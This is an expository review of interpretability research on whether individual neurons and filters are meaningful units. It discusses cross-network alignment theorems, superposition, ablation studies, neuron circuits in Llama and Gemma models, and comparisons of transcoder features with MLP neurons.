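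The theorem for ReLUs also allows a negative scaling factor, so two "matching" filters could respond to opposite patterns, such as an edge that is dark on the left and one that is dark on the right. This is possible because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) bend at the same place and differ only by x, a linear term that other units may be able to add.

A ReLU unit counts as used if its input is positive for some data and negative for other data, and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the fewest used units a layer needs for the given kind of network to solve it. If a task needs at least 300 used units in a layer of 512, at least 59% of the layer's units must have a match in any other network that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

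This does not explain why two networks would be weakly aligned at every layer. Thobani and colleagues trained several networks similar to AlexNet from different random seeds. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each ReLU, less so after it, and close again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem explains how this could happen. If two networks are weakly aligned at the final layer and no layer contains redundant units, their earlier layers are almost always weakly aligned too. If an earlier layer were not aligned, the ReLUs would carry the mismatch forward and the final layers would also differ.

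Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks, and between networks and brains, is "probably inevitable" for sufficiently hard tasks. That goes well beyond what anyone has shown about real networks. They list two untested assumptions: that networks have no redundant units, and that training doesn't steer them towards the rare exceptions to the theorem. They argue that widely used networks probably need a large share of their units, since making models bigger keeps improving them. They suggest testing this by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

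The theorem for exact alignment also requires the two networks to be weakly aligned at their outputs, which equal accuracy doesn't guarantee. If two classifiers each get 80% of photographs right but make different mistakes, their final scores differ, and the theorem doesn't apply. A second version of the theorem allows small differences, but its guarantee can weaken quickly at layers further from the output. If an error could triple at each step back through the network, it could be 243 times as large five layers earlier. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated how much errors can grow at each layer in practice, so we don't know whether the theorem guarantees any shared units for a given pair of real networks.

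In transformers, they prove matching results for the MLP neurons and for parts of the attention mechanism, but not for the coordinates of the residual stream. They use this to explain why an earlier study of vision transformers found no special axes in the stream. The theorem also doesn't explain the small effect that de Varda and colleagues found there. Adam remains one possible cause of that effect.

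### Agreement that single units can hide

Two networks might represent the same features and still have poorly matched units if they combine those features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much this lowers the correlation between units. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and a unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features.

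If both networks mix features, the correlation between matched units depends on which features each unit combines. Suppose the first network has one unit for cats and cars and another for dogs and clocks, while the second has one for cars and dogs and another for clocks and cats. Each unit then shares one feature with its best match, so the correlation is only 0.5, although both networks represent the same four features.

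To test whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. They arranged even the features they had in common differently, and almost no neuron's combination of features had a correlation above 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Longon and colleagues then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the directions the autoencoders found. For the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, these directions matched much better than the neurons did. With 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the matching score was close to a perfect 1. With 8 neurons the score went down, perhaps because the two networks had learned few features in common.

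These toy networks suggest that the theorem may be of limited use on hard tasks. They had no spare neurons, with 64 features and at most 32 neurons, but different starting weights still led to different arrangements. This doesn't disprove the theorem, because networks that mix features differently also make different errors, so they may not meet its condition that outputs be weakly aligned. But superposition always involves some error, so real networks may often fail to meet the theorem's conditions for the same reason.

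The results for real image networks were more mixed. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet and compared them on 50,000 photographs. In the deep layer of ResNet50, the autoencoders' directions matched better than single filters, but in the middle layer they matched worse. In the vision transformer, they matched better in both layers. Longon and colleagues suggest that deep layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are more likely to be in superposition, and that in ResNet50's middle layer the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

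ResNet50 is a better test for the dispute over filters than the transformer. In the transformer, Longon and colleagues took activations from the output of the MLP blocks, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. We would expect those coordinates to match poorly across networks even without superposition.

The same problem makes it hard to say why the match improves. An autoencoder would also raise the score if the features were only rotated relative to the filters, without superposition. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see how real networks arrange their features, and that the autoencoders may build new representations instead of undoing superposition. Still, their comparison has an advantage over de Varda and colleagues' best rotation. Each autoencoder found its directions without any information about the other network, so any good match between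 them wasn't the result of fitting.

The choice of method also affects the answer. Longon and colleagues used linear regression, which can combine many source units to predict each target unit. Directions from an autoencoder predicted the other network's single units better than the original units did. But when they used autoencoders for both networks, the predictions usually got worse, even though one-to-one matching had often shown an improvement. They think the errors of the two autoencoders add up, and that one-to-one matching benefits enough from separating the features to offset them.

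### Shared units with several meanings

A good match doesn't show that a unit has one meaning. If two networks both have a filter that responds to cats and cars for unrelated reasons, those filters have a correlation of 1. Longon and colleagues point out that networks could converge on similar arrangements of features in superposition, since a shared axis need not be interpretable. This could happen if the arrangement depends on which features occur together, because those co-occurrences are the same for two networks trained on the same photographs. The theorem on hard tasks doesn't rule this out, because it matches units by where their inputs cross zero, whatever those inputs represent.

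A poor match, however, doesn't show that the units are polysemantic. One network might have separate filters for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, while another has separate filters for large and small ones. All four filters would be easy to describe, but none would have a perfect match. The rotation test therefore can't show whether Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning. Moreover, De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, while most of Cammarata's claims about language models concern MLP neurons, where the argument for single units is much stronger.

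The results rule out the simplest version of both views. Rotation lowered the score in all 12 pairs of language models, which wouldn't have happened if the axes were arbitrary. But the original axes scored only 0.27, far lower than they would have if each axis carried one feature that every model shared. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" and suggest that they reflect a compromise between concentrating information to limit interference and fitting many features into a fixed number of dimensions.

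They suggest that language may push this compromise further towards mixing than vision does, because the same activations have to represent grammar, word meaning and the topic of the conversation at once. But Khosla and colleagues' image networks were convolutional, while the language results come from the residual stream, where the ReLU argument doesn't apply, so the difference may not come from language itself. Researchers could check this by running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models and on the residual streams of vision transformers.

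## Which directions the network computes with

Two networks can have the same axis even if later layers in both ignore it. Researchers have to change a filter or direction and measure the effect on the output to find out whether the network uses it.

### Removing a filter and removing a direction

The simplest causal test fixes a filter's output at one value for every input and measures how much worse the network performs. The value is usually zero or the filter's average output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both on small convolutional networks and found that using the average hurt performance more. They point out that fixing a filter at a value it rarely takes could itself hurt performance. This may explain the result, since a ReLU filter often outputs zero but rarely outputs its exact average.

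Removing an off-axis direction is harder. In the earlier example with filters for black-and-white images, mosaics and fur, an ordinary black-and-white photograph gives (5, 0, 0), which has a dot product of 3 with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). To remove the direction, we subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves (3.2, −2.4, 0). The mosaic filter now outputs −2.4, which is impossible after a ReLU.

If accuracy falls after this change, we don't know whether the network needed the direction or whether the later layers respond badly to activations that never occurred in training. Setting the −2.4 back to zero gives (3.2, 0, 0), which is a possible activation vector, but its dot product with the direction is 1.92, so some of the direction remains. Removing the first filter instead gives (0, 0, 0), which is a possible activation vector and contains nothing of the removed filter.

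A principal component can account for far more of a layer's variation than any one filter, so removing it may do more damage just because it changes the activations more. A fair comparison would have to use changes of the same size and keep the activations realistic.

A test that finds no damage can also be misleading. If two filters both detect dogs' ears and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either one alone will have no effect, even though the network depends on the pair.

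### Early results in image networks

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They wanted to know whether units that respond to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

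where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others.

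Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading. The warning is reasonable for "dog neurons", but class selectivity is different from feature selectivity. A filter that detects vertical edges responds to almost every class, so its class selectivity is near zero, yet losing it could harm the whole network. Such filters might explain the negative correlation in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure feature selectivity.

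Overall accuracy can also hide a filter's importance to a particular class. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing a filter that only one class depends on can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In a 2020 paper, David Bau and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing units on each class separately, in a network that recognises scenes. Removing a few units could make the network much worse at recognising one scene while barely affecting the others. The units that mattered most to a scene were often ones that detected things found there, such as snow for a ski resort.

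Morcos and colleagues tested other directions only by adding random noise to all units at once. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were more sensitive to both this noise and the removal of units than normally trained networks were. Since the noise pushes activations in every direction, the test can't show whether a particular combination of filters matters more than a single filter.

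They also trained 200 networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. The five that generalised best withstood the removal of filters better than the five that generalised worst. Removing one filter should therefore do little harm to a network that generalises well, even if its filters have clear roles.

### Tracing influence through neurons

Removing units one by one becomes impractical in a large language model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron has a separate activation at every word. Arora and colleagues therefore first estimate every neuron's influence, then test the most influential ones together.

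Their main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and changing the subject to "secretary" should reverse this. They measure performance as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. A set of neurons that accounts for such a behaviour is called a circuit.

To estimate a neuron's influence, we can multiply the change in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of the score difference with respect to that activation. This estimate would be exact if the rest of the model were linear, but the slope can change as the activation changes. For example, Llama's MLPs contain the SiLU function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. An input of 1 gives an output of 0.73, but the slope there is 0.93, so multiplying the input by the slope overstates its contribution.

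Integrated Gradients handles this by averaging the slope over several points between the two activations. It needs a separate calculation for each point, ten in this study, and the result can still be noisy. The alternative, RelP, freezes SiLU's multiplier at its value for the current sentence, 0.73 in the example, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant. RelP does something similar for the model's attention and normalisation steps, and needs only one backward calculation.

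Arora and colleagues use these estimates only to choose the circuit. They then test it on the original model by replacing the activations of all the other neurons with their averages. Suppose the score difference is 6 in the full model, 1 when every neuron is at its average, and 5 when only the circuit's neurons keep their normal activations. The circuit's faithfulness is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. They also do the reverse, replacing the circuit's activations with their averages and leaving the other neurons unchanged. If the difference falls to 2, the "completeness" score is (2 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.2. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

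They chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, were enough to get close to perfect on both measures. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed about as many parts. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, and the neurons also did well when the method used only one sentence from each pair.

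Earlier work found that neurons were much worse than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this mostly to the choice of coordinates. The earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of these output coordinates. Switching from Integrated Gradients to RelP eliminated the remaining difference.

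This fits the argument that a unit-by-unit nonlinearity makes axes special, but it isn't a rotation test, because the MLP's output has only 4,096 coordinates and so is not just a rotated version of the 14,336 neurons. A better control would rotate the neurons' activations and trace circuits along the new axes. The autoencoders also take their input from other parts of the model, such as the MLP's output, so the study doesn't compare neurons with learned mixtures of the same neurons.

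A more basic problem with using these circuits to defend single neurons is that a circuit of 200 neurons also preserves every mixture of those neurons. If the model represents "plural subject" with a combination of eight neurons, the circuit will include all eight and be just as faithful as if each neuron represented something separate. The small circuits show that the model doesn't need activity spread over most of its neurons for this task, but not that it uses the 200 neurons individually.

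### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment comes closer to testing the roles of particular neurons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used learned features to trace these steps in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

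Their method returned 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, written automatically by another system, and sorted them into six groups that match the categories found in the other model: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

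In a majority of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron is described roughly as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The effect is good evidence that a model can use a single neuron for a recognisable step, and it would be hard to explain if neurons were arbitrary axes.

The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. The 23 neurons are 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some descriptions also don't fit their groups well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words that end in "un". A group may still do what its name suggests, but the names make the individual neurons look more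 consistent than they are.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Transcoders allow a more direct comparison between neurons and learned directions. A transcoder is a wider, sparse network trained to predict one MLP layer's output from that layer's input, using only a few of its many features at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, usually reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which reads the input, and a decoder direction, which writes the output.

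Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of the transcoder's features are close copies of neurons. If neurons were a poor description of the layer, we would expect the transcoder to learn quite different features.

To compare the two, they first define a reading direction for each neuron. In the models they studied, a neuron's activation is σ(g) · u, where g and u are the dot products of the input with two weight vectors and σ is a function such as SiLU. When the activation is strongly positive, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of the two vectors, and when it is strongly negative, to their difference. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, much like Cammarata's "poles". The writing direction is the fixed vector the neuron adds to the layer's output, with its sign reversed for negative activations.

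A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above a threshold, 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. This can't happen by chance, because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The share of neuron features depends heavily on how they are counted. The table gives results for four transcoders of equal width at a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

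| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the list, but they are active far more often than the other features. Their share rises with model size, at least partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder stays the same width.

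With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, neuron features account for more than half of activations in only seven of the 13 transcoders. The paper's headline claim, that they account for more than half in late layers, therefore doesn't hold for every transcoder. The share ranges from 14% to 59%, and for Gemma 3 12B it is 43% instead of 73.7%. Early layers usually have fewer neuron features.

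A neuron's activation also usually predicts very well whether the feature that copies it is active, although the feature is more selective. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron.

### What the other features look like

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the unmatched features mostly reveal little about the original layer, partly because these features are less likely to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In the narrowest transcoder they trained for this test, which had 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, and slightly under half of those were neuron features.

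Another reason comes from the layer's Jacobian, the table of how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. Agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The neuron features alone did as well, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Nearly all of the transcoder's modest success at reproducing the layer's response therefore came from its copies of neurons.

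Many unmatched features stayed partly aligned with their random starting directions. After training, the median unmatched feature had a cosine of 0.48 with its starting direction, while neuron features were almost perpendicular to theirs. A researcher who interprets an unmatched feature like this may be partly interpreting the random numbers that training started from.

These problems are serious for transcoders, but they depend on how the transcoders are trained. The figures on reappearance and starting directions come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared after retraining. Only about 13,000 features were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features didn't match a neuron. Most of the unmatched features that were still active had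 also moved well away from their starting directions. The paper doesn't explain these features, so its suggestion that neuron features may be the only consistent structure is too strong.

Some unmatched features are also useful to people. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers looked for the neuron or transcoder feature that best detected each pair in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The chosen transcoder feature's top example contained the pair 75.6% of the time, while the chosen neuron's top example almost never did. The test only measures what a direction responds to, so we don't know whether the model itself uses a separate feature for each pair.

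Interventions give mixed results. In one test, researchers kept only the most active neurons at each word and trained a linear correction to the output. This changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Much of what the transcoder learned therefore seems to improve that accuracy without affecting the predictions. But the neurons did badly without the correction, and the comparison favours them because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original predictions.

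They also examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had found 28 neurons in one layer whose removal cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same part of the output. The writing directions of 63 of these features closely match those of neurons, while the other 24 match less well.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
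|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing only the 24 weaker matches had no noticeable effect, which Shabalin and Piotrowski take as a sign that they are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 features lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing only the other 63, which is hard to explain if the 24 contribute nothing. This looks more like the case of the two ear filters, where one group can make up for the loss of the other. The weaker matches may still be poor copies of the same neurons, but together they contribute to the calculation.

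### Grouping the neurons

Even if neurons are the right parts, a list of them may not explain much. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the agreement task, they also needed about 100,000 links between the 1,000 most influential neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups, and have since built an automated system for this.

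A circuit can look harder to interpret than it is when its neurons are poorly described, so better descriptions would help with part of the problem. When the researchers read the examples for one neuron in the agreement circuit, they found that it fires on plural nouns in several languages. Its automatic description mentions words for "qualities or categories" but not grammar.

But some neurons seem to have a specific meaning only in combination with others. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in one layer. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to many colours and the word "colour" itself, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of text such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". Red is what the three have in common, though none of them responds only to red.

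A transcoder for the same layer did have features whose top examples were all the word "red". The writing direction of one of them is about 0.68 of the first neuron plus 0.38 of the colour neuron, with smaller amounts of two others. This mixture has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. This is one hand-picked case, and the researchers call their evidence weak, but it shows how a small combination could be clearer than any neuron in it.

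Groups like this narrow the gap between the two views. When Arora and colleagues multiply the activations of several neurons in one layer by the same number, they move the activation vector along an off-axis direction. Their "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups each include two neurons from the same layer, so they are partly combinations too, though they also span more than one layer. These groups involve far fewer neurons than a random direction does. Shafran and colleagues' steering directions are in between, with over a hundred neurons each.

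As with the NMF factors, changing a group's neurons together can alter the output even if the model never uses the group as a unit. But if a later neuron responds only when "red or transparent" and "colour" are active together, the combination has an effect that neither neuron has alone. Researchers could test for this by changing the neurons separately, then together, and checking whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The experiments on state capitals and on "red" don't include this comparison.
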